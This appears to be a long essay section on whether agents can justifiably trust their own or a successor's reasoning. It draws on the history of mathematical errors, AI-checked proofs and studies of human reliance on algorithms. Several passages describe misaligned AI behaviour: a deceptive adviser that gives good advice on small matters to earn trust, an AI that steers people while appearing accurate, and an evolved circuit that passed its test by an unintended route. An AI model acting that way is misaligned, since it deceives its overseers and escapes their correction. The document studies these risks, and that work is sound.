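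### Whether a group can know what no member has checked

Nobody has checked the whole classification of finite simple groups, or every line of Flyspeck, so it is unclear who, if anyone, knows that these theorems are true. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a person can have good reasons to believe something because they have good reasons to think that someone else does. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have justified the result alone. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does. He accepted that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence.

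This last condition separates two situations in which no member has checked a complete proof. Today, no one person has checked the whole classification, but specialists have worked through its parts. In 1983, nobody could have checked the quasithin case, because it had no complete proof. The infinite line of thesis advisers, each of whom heard a theorem from the one before, fails in the same way. On Hardwig's account, the community could know the classification on the strength of its proof today, but not in 1983. People who cite a theorem usually can't tell which situation they are in.

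Kenny Easwaran (2009) argued that for mathematicians to accept a proof, it must be *transferable*, meaning that a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps. Tanswell and Berg discuss his view.

The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers does not meet this condition. It chooses numbers at random and does a quick calculation on the candidate with each. A prime passes every time. If an odd candidate above 9 is not prime, at least three-quarters of the possible choices expose it, so its chance of passing with fifty random choices is at most 1 in 4⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. This is far more reliable than an ordinary published proof. But while readers of a transferable proof don't have to trust its author, readers of these results must trust that the tester chose at random, since a dishonest tester could have kept only the choices that the candidate passed.

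Easwaran's condition, which concerns whether an expert could check a proof, complements Hardwig's argument about what people are entitled to believe when they have not checked it. Mathematicians can reasonably rely on a proof they have not read partly because any expert who becomes suspicious can read it without the author's cooperation.

Very long proofs strain this arrangement. Tanswell and Berg point out that the original four-colour proof, with all its cases written out, might count as transferable because it is self-contained, or might not, because no person could get through it. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko concluded that it was not a traditional proof, because its length made it rely on a computer experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied convincingly that traditional proofs also rely on an empirical assumption, that people did their sums correctly. For proofs of this size, it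 seems more reasonable to ask that each part can be checked by some expert than that a single expert can check every part.

### What the parent would have to copy

Mathematicians' confidence in one another's work comes in degrees, as the 99 per cent confidence in the Kepler proof shows, and it varies with the author and the subject. This differs from the trust that the parent in the tiling model needs to have in its successor. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that referees relax with an author whose earlier papers have held up, but become careful again when that author moves into an unfamiliar field. They read recent graduates' papers more strictly, and some established authors have a reputation for carelessness.

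Mathematicians can also change their minds about a proof. One interviewee withdrew a paper that a leading journal had already accepted, after finding a fatal mistake in the page proofs. Mathematicians can remain unconvinced even after a proof is published. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that it had a gap that no small change could repair. The journal of Mochizuki's institute published the proof in 2021, with Mochizuki excluded from the decision, but the mathematical community has not accepted it.

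Unlike the parent, mathematicians do not have to approve proofs in advance. They can still check them later, and waiting is usually safe because a false lemma in a journal rarely does much harm before somebody notices it.

This trust is also spread over many people, which complicates the argument from human self-trust, because that argument is about a single agent. Mathematics is reliable in large part because proofs are checked by other people, who do not share all of the author's blind spots. If people are computable, a community of them is computable too, so the argument might still work if the community is treated as the agent. A designer who wanted to copy such a community would then need many reasoners that differ from one another, which a line of identical successors would not provide.

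## How often mathematicians have been wrong

Mathematicians check one another's proofs and still accept some that are wrong, so human reasoners may be unsound. If they are also inconsistent, their self-trust is no counterexample to Löb's theorem, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own soundness schema. Unsoundness alone doesn't make this possible, because a consistent theory of ordinary strength can't prove its own soundness schema even if it proves some falsehoods.

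### Systems whose authors believed them

In 1893 Gottlob Frege published the first volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik*, in which he tried to derive arithmetic from logic alone. One of his axioms, Basic Law V, implies that every concept has a class containing exactly the things that fall under it. Around 1901 Bertrand Russell thought of the concept "class that is not a member of itself". Call its class R. If R is a member of itself, it doesn't fall under the concept, so it isn't a member. If R is not a member of itself, it does fall under the concept, so it is a member.

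Russell told Frege about the contradiction in a letter, *BR to Gottlob Frege, 16 June 1902*, which mentions that he had known the book for a year and a half. The contradiction had been there for nine years, and the second volume was already in press. Frege was "thunderstruck", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege (1848—1925)*, and hurriedly wrote an appendix. It proposed that two concepts could share a class even if that class itself fell under only one of them. Russell thought this was probably correct, though he had reservations. He also believed for a time that he had found his own solution, but later noted that it was wrong, according to *Russell to Frege, 24 May 1903*. Frege's repair failed too, because it implies that no two different objects exist, and arithmetic needs at least two numbers.

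Most of Frege's mathematics survived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic*, the essential steps in his derivation of the basic laws of arithmetic need only the principle that two concepts have the same number of instances exactly when those instances can be paired off. That principle is consistent if ordinary mathematics is, and Frege needed Basic Law V mainly to derive it.

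Alonzo Church wanted to base logic on functions instead of classes, and published his system in two papers in 1932 and 1933. The second paper corrected a contradiction in the first version. Church proposed to keep deriving consequences until a contradiction appeared, or until the lack of one made consistency empirically probable. Stephen Kleene, who took Church's course on the system in the autumn of 1931 (Kleene 1981), developed arithmetic within it. In 1935 he and J. Barkley Rosser, another of Church's students, published a proof that the system was inconsistent.

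Their proof adapted an old paradox about definitions. Given a list of every definable function on the whole numbers, one can define a function that differs from the nth function on the list when applied to n. This function is definable, but it can't be on the list. Haskell Curry later found a much shorter contradiction, the one about Santa Claus on which the proof of Löb's theorem is modelled. Church kept the lambda calculus, the part of his system that describes how to apply functions, and he and Rosser proved it consistent in 1936. Rosser later explained why it matters so much for computer software.

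Rosser also found the contradiction in W. V. O. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940), two years after the book came out. Quine had blocked Russell's paradox by allowing only some classes to be members of others. But his rule still allowed the class of all ordinals to be a member, and that class would have an ordinal of its own, larger than every ordinal, including itself. Hao Wang found a stricter rule, which Quine adopted in the 1951 edition. The repaired system is consistent if an earlier, simpler system of Quine's is.

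The quickest refutation was of Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, which he circulated in 1971. In a type theory, every object belongs to a type, such as "number", and Martin-Löf included a type of all types, which belonged to itself. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction within about a year, using an argument similar to Rosser's. Martin-Löf had given a proof that every calculation in the theory ends, which would imply that the theory is consistent, but the proof relied on the same kind of assumption as the theory. His next version replaced the type of all types with a series of types, each belonging to the next, an approach the proof checker Lean also uses.

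Careful people built these four systems and wrote out every rule, but in each case someone else found a contradiction. All four systems failed where they allowed something to apply to itself or to a totality that included it. An agent that asserts trust in all of its own conclusions is making the same sort of claim, since that assertion is one of the conclusions it covers.

The theories that most mathematicians rely on have a better record. Nobody has found a contradiction in PA or ZFC in about a century of heavy use. In 2011 Edward Nelson, a respected mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Terence Tao pointed out a flaw within days, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

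### Errors in single proofs

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. He supposed that some maps need five, and took one of these with as few countries as possible. It must contain a country X with at most five neighbours. Without X, the map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for the rest. Kempe then had to free a colour for X.

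His method works if X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. He starts from the red neighbour and collects every country reachable through red and green countries alone. If the green neighbour is not among them, he swaps red and green in the collection. The red neighbour turns green, and X can be red. If the green neighbour is among them, a chain of red and green countries separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so the same swap works with blue and yellow.

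When X has five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap is safe alone, but the first can break the chain that made the second safe. In 1890, eleven years after Kempe's proof, Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens. Kempe admitted that he could not repair the proof. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four are enough still uses Kempe's chains.

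Peter Guthrie Tait had published a different proof of the four-colour theorem in 1880. It assumed that, on maps of a certain kind, one can always walk along the borders and visit every corner exactly once before returning to the start. Julius Petersen objected to this in 1891, and in 1946 William Tutte found a map with no such route. So for a decade mathematicians had two wrong proofs of the theorem, although the theorem itself is true.

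Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, relied for much of his work on a paper from the early 1990s that several groups had studied in seminars. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on it at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for the applications.

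Voevodsky had also published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to it. Simpson did not identify the faulty step, and Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013, when he saw that Simpson was right. He concluded that mathematicians seldom check a difficult argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. He began checking his own proofs by computer and promoted a new foundation for mathematics that builds on Martin-Löf's type theory.

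In Rorvig's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard similarly says there is a "non-zero chance" that "some of our great castles are built ...", which is a much weaker claim than the headline.

Kempe's and Tait's theorem was true, but other published proofs have had false conclusions. A comment on Lipton's *Guessing the Truth* describes a published proof that no polynomial of the form (((x² − a)² − b)² − c)² − d, where a, b, c and d are whole numbers, has sixteen different whole-number roots. Somebody later found one that does, with roots including 11, 77 and 367. Lipton's main examples are conjectures that people believed without proof, such as one Leonhard Euler made in 1769 that was disproved in 1966. Those are weaker evidence about self-trust, because nobody thought they had proved them.

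### What the estimates of error rates are worth

The oldest collections of errors are lists, such as Maurice Lecat's 1935 book of mistakes by several hundred mathematicians, but we can't tell from a list how many theorems were correct. Counting published corrections isn't much better. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) observes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that journals rarely publish them and that many errors are known only to specialists.

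In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an AI system to referee tens of thousands of papers and reports error rates from 3.6 per cent in geometric topology to 13.6 per cent in history and general articles. These figures deserve little weight because the paper is inconsistent. It gives the rate for category theory as 6.1 per cent in some places and zero in others, and the total number of papers as 37,000 in the abstract and 65,000 in the conclusion. The system found mistakes in seven papers by Euler, but in four of those cases it also marked its own attempt as wrong.

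A later study used a better method, searching for explicit counterexamples, which are easier to verify than general complaints about a proof. Tim Gehrunger describes the study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and his colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of recent papers, most of them not yet refereed, and look for counterexamples. The model then verified each counterexample and sorted the papers by the worst problem it had found.

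| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error, so a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The model found something literally false in nearly two-thirds of the earlier papers, but only about one in eleven of those had a major error. That is still about 6 per cent of all the earlier papers, which matters to anyone who builds on recent work. If a mathematician relied on the main theorems of ten such papers, and the errors were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of the papers had a major error.

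The later sample contains only two papers with major errors. If the rate had not changed, a result that low would happen about once in a hundred samples. Gehrunger suggests that authors had begun to run AI checks before posting their papers. But some of the papers were partly written by AI, and a model may be worse at detecting errors in arguments like its own.

Counterexample searches also cannot detect bad proofs of true theorems. Even a perfect search would not have found the error in Kempe's paper, since no map needs five colours. A search can miss a false theorem, too, if its smallest counterexample is too complicated to find. The study therefore measures only how often theorems are false, and may overestimate or underestimate that.

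Castillo-Ramirez checked a few dozen published papers with AI and confirmed all five of the mistakes it reported, though nobody knows how many it missed. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a proof misdescribed some of the objects but the theorem still seems to hold. A former student had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Some of the other mistakes were in published theorems that have real counterexamples.

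### Wrong theorems and wrong translations

Formalization can find broken proofs as well as false theorems, because a proof checker will not accept a gap. Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in the proof of a published geometry theorem by Vladimir Shchur while formalizing it. They repaired the proof, and the theorem was correct as stated. This is the usual outcome when people formalize well-known results, though many readers have already checked such results.

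Large-scale formalization introduces its own errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers fifty theorems from one of the most selective journals. After people had written and reviewed the formal statements, AI audits found problems in eighteen. In seven cases, the published theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. In the other eleven, the formalizers had made the mistake.

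In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a much larger collection. Its AI had translated 27,939 papers into Lean, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that 1,109 of the records, about 4 per cent, list a key result as refuted. In one paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a quantity reaches its minimum. The AI gave an example in which the quantity gets ever closer to zero without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems.

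Some of the refuted statements may be mistranslations, which Lean can't detect, so the 4 per cent is not an error rate. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to check the translations, and DeepMind had not contacted the papers' authors. Mistranslations can also pass as successful translations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports Meta's announcement that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. Meta said it had formalized 56 per cent of the statements in one of the books, but a reader who examined it could not find a single accurate translation.

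These results show that mathematicians are unsound, in the sense that some of what they regard as proved is false. They also suggest that mathematicians' conclusions are more reliable than their arguments for them, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

### Why people survive contradictions

From 1998 to 2013, the mathematical literature contained both Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem and Simpson's counterexample. In a classical theory, that would be enough to prove anything:

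1. The theorem is true.
2. So either the theorem is true or 0 = 1.
3. The theorem is false.
4. So 0 = 1.

Each step is valid, but nobody reasoned this way. A person who accepts line 1 has no reason to write down line 2, and a person who notices that they accept both line 1 and line 3 gives one of them up. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions for doing this rationally. Someone who gives up a belief must also give up enough others that it no longer follows from those that remain, but should keep as many as possible.

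Logic alone does not determine what to give up when a contradiction appears. Russell's paradox follows from Basic Law V and a few elementary steps. Frege could in principle have rejected one of the steps, but he blamed the law, which he found less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic After the Paradox* notes that he went on teaching and writing about logic long afterwards. PA has no procedure for choosing what to give up, since a theory cannot drop an axiom.

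People can also work with a contradiction for a long time if they keep its two sides apart. To find the slope of x², early users of calculus took a tiny quantity o, calculated ((x + o)² − x²)/o = 2x + o, and then dropped the remaining o to get 2x. The division requires o to be nonzero, but the last step treats it as zero. George Berkeley ridiculed this in 1734, but mathematicians kept getting correct answers because they divided first and dropped o afterwards. They replaced the method with a consistent one in the nineteenth century. Voevodsky suggested in a 2010 lecture that if the foundations of mathematics proved inconsistent, people could still use them, provided they had a separate way to recognise reliable proofs.

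### Self-trust without soundness

One could conclude that useful self-trust doesn't require soundness. Frege trusted an inconsistent system for nine years and discovered a good deal of true mathematics with it. An artificial agent might do the same. If the parent in the tiling model reasoned in an inconsistent theory whose shortest proof of a contradiction was a million lines long, but acted only on short proofs, it might never use the contradiction.

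But this would not work for an agent whose inconsistency came from asserted self-trust. With the soundness schema, Löb's argument proves any sentence in a dozen lines, so the agent could easily "prove" that a disastrous action achieves its goal. It would have to recognise and refuse that argument, which amounts to not fully believing the schema. Frege's example therefore supports practical self-trust in an unsound system, but not asserted self-trust.

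The record better fits the other reading, that unsound reasoners succeed only when somebody catches their errors in time. Heawood, Rosser, Girard and Simpson all corrected other people's errors, and Voevodsky found the error in his own lemma only after seven years, during lectures in which a colleague was checking each step. The delays did little damage because mathematicians could withdraw a false theorem and rebuild whatever depended on it.

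This also means that human reliability depends on the amount of checking relative to the amount of work to be checked. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that people come to believe a theorem only after others have read, criticised and used it, which takes scarce attention. They complain that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once in October 2026. They go too far in dismissing machine-checked proofs, because a correct kernel doesn't become less reliable as it checks more of them, but checking the formal statements still takes human attention.

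The parent may not get a chance to withdraw its approval of a successor. If it relied on a proof that was convincing but wrong, like Kempe's, someone would have to find the error, as Heawood did, before the successor began to act.

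## Trusting experts and machines more capable than oneself

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did, and none of them was nearly that good. They still had good reason to expect it to play well.

Like the programmers, a parent that builds a more capable successor cannot check the successor's decisions for mistakes beforehand, because it cannot predict them. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about an agent without being able to predict its actions in detail.

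### Expecting good moves without knowing them

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching a tree of possible continuations:

1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for several moves ahead.
2. It gave each position at the end of a line a score, based on such things as the pieces left and the safety of the kings.
3. It worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply with the worst score for Deep Blue and that it would choose the best for itself.
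4. It played the move that came out highest.

Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second. Someone who understands its search procedure can argue that, whatever move it chooses, the search found nothing better against the opponent's best replies. If the scores it gives positions are a good guide to who is winning, the move will probably be strong. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes the programmers as having an abstract but well-justified belief that the machine was trying to win and reasoned effectively to that end.

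The programmers' argument covers every move without mentioning any particular one. The parent's proof in the tiling model is general in the same way, since it has to cover whatever action the successor takes. But the programmers needed much less certainty than the parent does. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and the first game of the 1997 match, and nobody concluded that building it had been a mistake. The programmers had graded trust in its moves, which Löb's theorem does not forbid.

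People also reason this way about themselves. A chess player who decides to think for another minute expects the extra thought to improve the move, without knowing what the thought will be. As Arbital points out, a player who expected to spend that minute working out how to lose would stop thinking.

### Understanding, records and shared aims

The programmers' confidence rested partly on knowing why the method works. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that anyone who builds a smarter-than-human system needs an exact account of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system should solve it. They consider even extensive testing insufficient if only a gut feeling suggests that the system will keep working outside the tests.

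In 1836, nobody had a clear explanation of how a machine could play chess well, and Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible games. Nobody could build this player because the tree is far too large, but it explains why searching part of the tree is sensible. Nobody has a comparably clear explanation of why a large language model gives good answers, so its users have to rely mostly on other grounds for trusting it.

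A record of good results is the most common of these, but it can mislead if conditions change. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a program that evolved circuits by trial and error was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It produced a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test, but would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

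Outsiders can also misread a single result. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver describes how Deep Blue made a baffling move late in the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, who took it as a sign of very deep calculation. One of the programmers later told Silver that a bug had made the machine pick the move at random.

A track record is even weaker evidence about an agent that knows people are watching. In a profile for MATS, Abram Demski points out that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often on purpose. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an adviser has aims that conflict with yours, and that such an adviser would give good advice on small matters to gain your trust. Both kinds of adviser are then equally likely to give you a thousand pieces of good advice on small matters, so your credence that the adviser's aims conflict with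 yours should stay at 10 per cent. Similarly, Roxanne's logbook gave her no evidence about whether her fuel gauge was reliable.

Whether to trust a better-informed adviser depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the adviser is to be aligned. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a decision-maker who has some private information and hears from a better-informed adviser. The decision-maker knows the probability that the adviser is aligned and reports truthfully. Suppose that following the advice gains you $10 if the adviser is aligned and loses you $1,000 if not. You gain on average only if the chance of alignment is above about 99 per cent. A 90 per cent chance is therefore too low for this decision, though it is high enough for choosing a restaurant.

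### What people do with an algorithm's advice

Psychologists have measured how well people's reliance on algorithms matches the algorithms' accuracy. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) paid people for accurately forecasting business students' performance from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice forecasts. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had.

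People's forecasts in this task had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's, so the model was the better choice. Even people who had watched it outperform them tended to reject it. They were right that it made mistakes, but their choice should have depended on whether it made fewer than they did.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same number, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

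> weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from "people". A weight of 0.45 means that someone who guesses 180 pounds and then hears 160 settles on 171, which is 45% of the way to the advice.

The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also chose it. But people's trust did not track reliability well in either case. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

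Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI. Two of the experiments show how the combination can do better or worse than the best of the two alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
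|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

This was the general pattern. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A plausible explanation is that people who know a task well can also tell when to overrule the AI. If so, people are least skilled at deferring when the system is more capable than they are, which is the case that matters for the parent. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

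People now ask language models for specialised advice on almost anything, and Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that the models' reliability and calibration therefore matter a great deal for people's choices. Recent experiments have found more often that people trust the models too much than that they trust them too little. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases and a language model's advice on them. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

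In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer and let them consult an AI assistant. They secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. Accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Many people evidently followed it without checking, although the puzzles were short enough to check.

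Experience does not always correct such misjudgements. In a 2025 study by the evaluation organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and were allowed to use AI tools on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. They expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed that the tools had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The tools have improved enormously since, but the programmers were wrong about what had already happened to them, which shows that a remembered record can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

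### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can check some answers without trusting the source, who may be dishonest, incompetent or guessing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute.

A forced checkmate in two moves is easy to verify, but most chess moves are not. For example, no short calculation shows that a quiet move in the middle of the game was the best one.

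Mathematical proofs can be checked, and in 2026 this let people accept results from systems that nobody fully understands. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed outgrows every fixed power of the grid's size, n.

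Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of about exp((log n)^(4/3)) steps, and OpenAI's gives about exp((log n)^(5/4)), leaving out constants. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals exp(k × log n), and both (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) eventually exceed k × log n for every k.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and lists only its model Claude as author. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), it came with 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and OpenAI's proof, released less than four hours later, came with 440,000. No mathematician had yet read all of Anthropic's proof, but Aaronson considered the proofs certified well beyond what a journal normally demands. This is reasonable because the checker is far simpler than the models, and a false step would have to get past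 it even if a model were careless or deceitful.

People still need to carefully read the statement that Lean checked. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. Yet Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, gives the title of Anthropic's paper as "VP ≠ VNP over every field", which includes those systems. The theorem can still hold there because it can use a different polynomial. A reader has to check the definitions to see this, but not all 73,000 lines.

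Some people rely on a Lean proof without having looked at it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weak form of a theorem about quantum games, and an OpenAI model later proved the strong form. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the model's proof is correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization", though he expects to need time to digest it. He trusts this report about a checker as mathematicians ordinarily trust their colleagues. This is much safer than trusting the model, since anyone who doubts the report can run the check.

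Formal verification has also tested mathematicians' trust in one another. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups in November 2026. The work uncovered 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. This confirmed what specialists had believed for decades, that the proof contained errors of this kind and that the theorem was nevertheless proved.

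### Proofs that people made their own

For other results of 2026, people revised the machine's proof. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had found. The paper refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. One problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the exponent in the running time could not fall below 2, and the paper lowers it to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save about 1 per cent of the steps if nothing else changed, but many other results relied on the assumption.

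Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did something similar in November with a fast method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI entirely generated the main ideas. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified it.

Simplifying a proof is a demanding test of whether one understands it. It also produces a proof that other people can check and build on without the model. A Lean file guarantees that the theorem is true but may not help anyone understand why.

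In their rules for 2027, the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded to this gap. They observed that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video of an author explaining the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. The video is evidence that a person understands the argument and can answer for it, but it does little to show that a theorem is true, since Kempe could have explained his mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem very well.

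### Decisions that nobody can check

Suppose the model that proved VP ≠ VNP also recommends how to design its successor. People can accept the proof if they trust the checker and the theorem is stated correctly, but they have no such check for the recommendation. If they adopt it because the model is smarter than they are, they rely on both its competence and its aims, which is the kind of trust the tiling problem is about. They may learn that the recommendation was wrong only after the successor is running.

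Demanding a proof with each recommendation would require the designers to define a good successor in a formal language, and a proof checker cannot detect whether they have left something out of that definition. They would also have to wait for each proof before acting. The parent has to approve a successor that will act without asking, so it needs grounds for trusting proofs and decisions that do not exist yet.

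The success of AI mathematics is therefore weak evidence that people can safely delegate decisions. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time could be extremely useful for finding proofs, because the checker would reject the other 99 per cent of its attempts. The same success rate would be disastrous in an agent that acts on its own conclusions.

### When one agent can justifiably trust another

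Under Demski and colleagues' definition, an agent trusts its later self if it does not want to modify that self. The definition also applies to one agent trusting another, and it is relative to a list of possible modifications. A passenger who would not touch the aircraft's controls trusts the pilot's flying, but might still want to change the pilot's choice of music.

When people consider trusting an AI system, the question is whether they would have reason to wish it were different. An AI that trusts people should be content to let them make their own choices, including the choice to shut it down.

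By this standard, Dietvorst's participants did not trust the model. Similarly, in a later experiment by the same researchers, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model's forecasts if they could adjust them, even by only a little. Trust in this sense is not enough, because someone who cannot see what is wrong with a system, or whom the system has misled, may not want to change it either. Saying when the trustor is right is harder than defining trust.

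Demski's theorems in the 2025 paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski describes a successor paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own reasoning. This is somewhat more realistic as a model of people, who can damage their judgment with a drink or a bad habit without intending to change how they reason.

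Demski's current project studies trust between two logical inductors, one representing human progress and the other AI. As Demski (2026) explains in *What comes with cheap math*, the project applies the work of Dorst and colleagues on deference, which gives a criterion for when the human inductor should defer to the AI one. Demski and Anson Berns have been testing particular proposals against this criterion, with Demski looking mainly for proposals that pass and Berns for ones that fail.

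Demski notes that the model treats decisions naively and ignores self-fulfilling predictions. An AI that foresaw how people would react to its advice could satisfy an accuracy criterion and still steer them. The model also addresses only whether the AI has the right target, not whether training would produce an AI that pursues it.

The project is an example of relying on a more capable reasoner. Claude wrote most of the mathematics and verified it in Lean. At the time of writing, Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements, and instead questioned AI systems about whether the formal versions matched the claims. This exposed large gaps several times, and Demski expected to find more. Almost any theorem can be proved by adding assumptions, and Lean accepts them. It can confirm that a theorem about trust follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem describes a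 kind of trust people should have. Demski was therefore working through the results slowly by hand.
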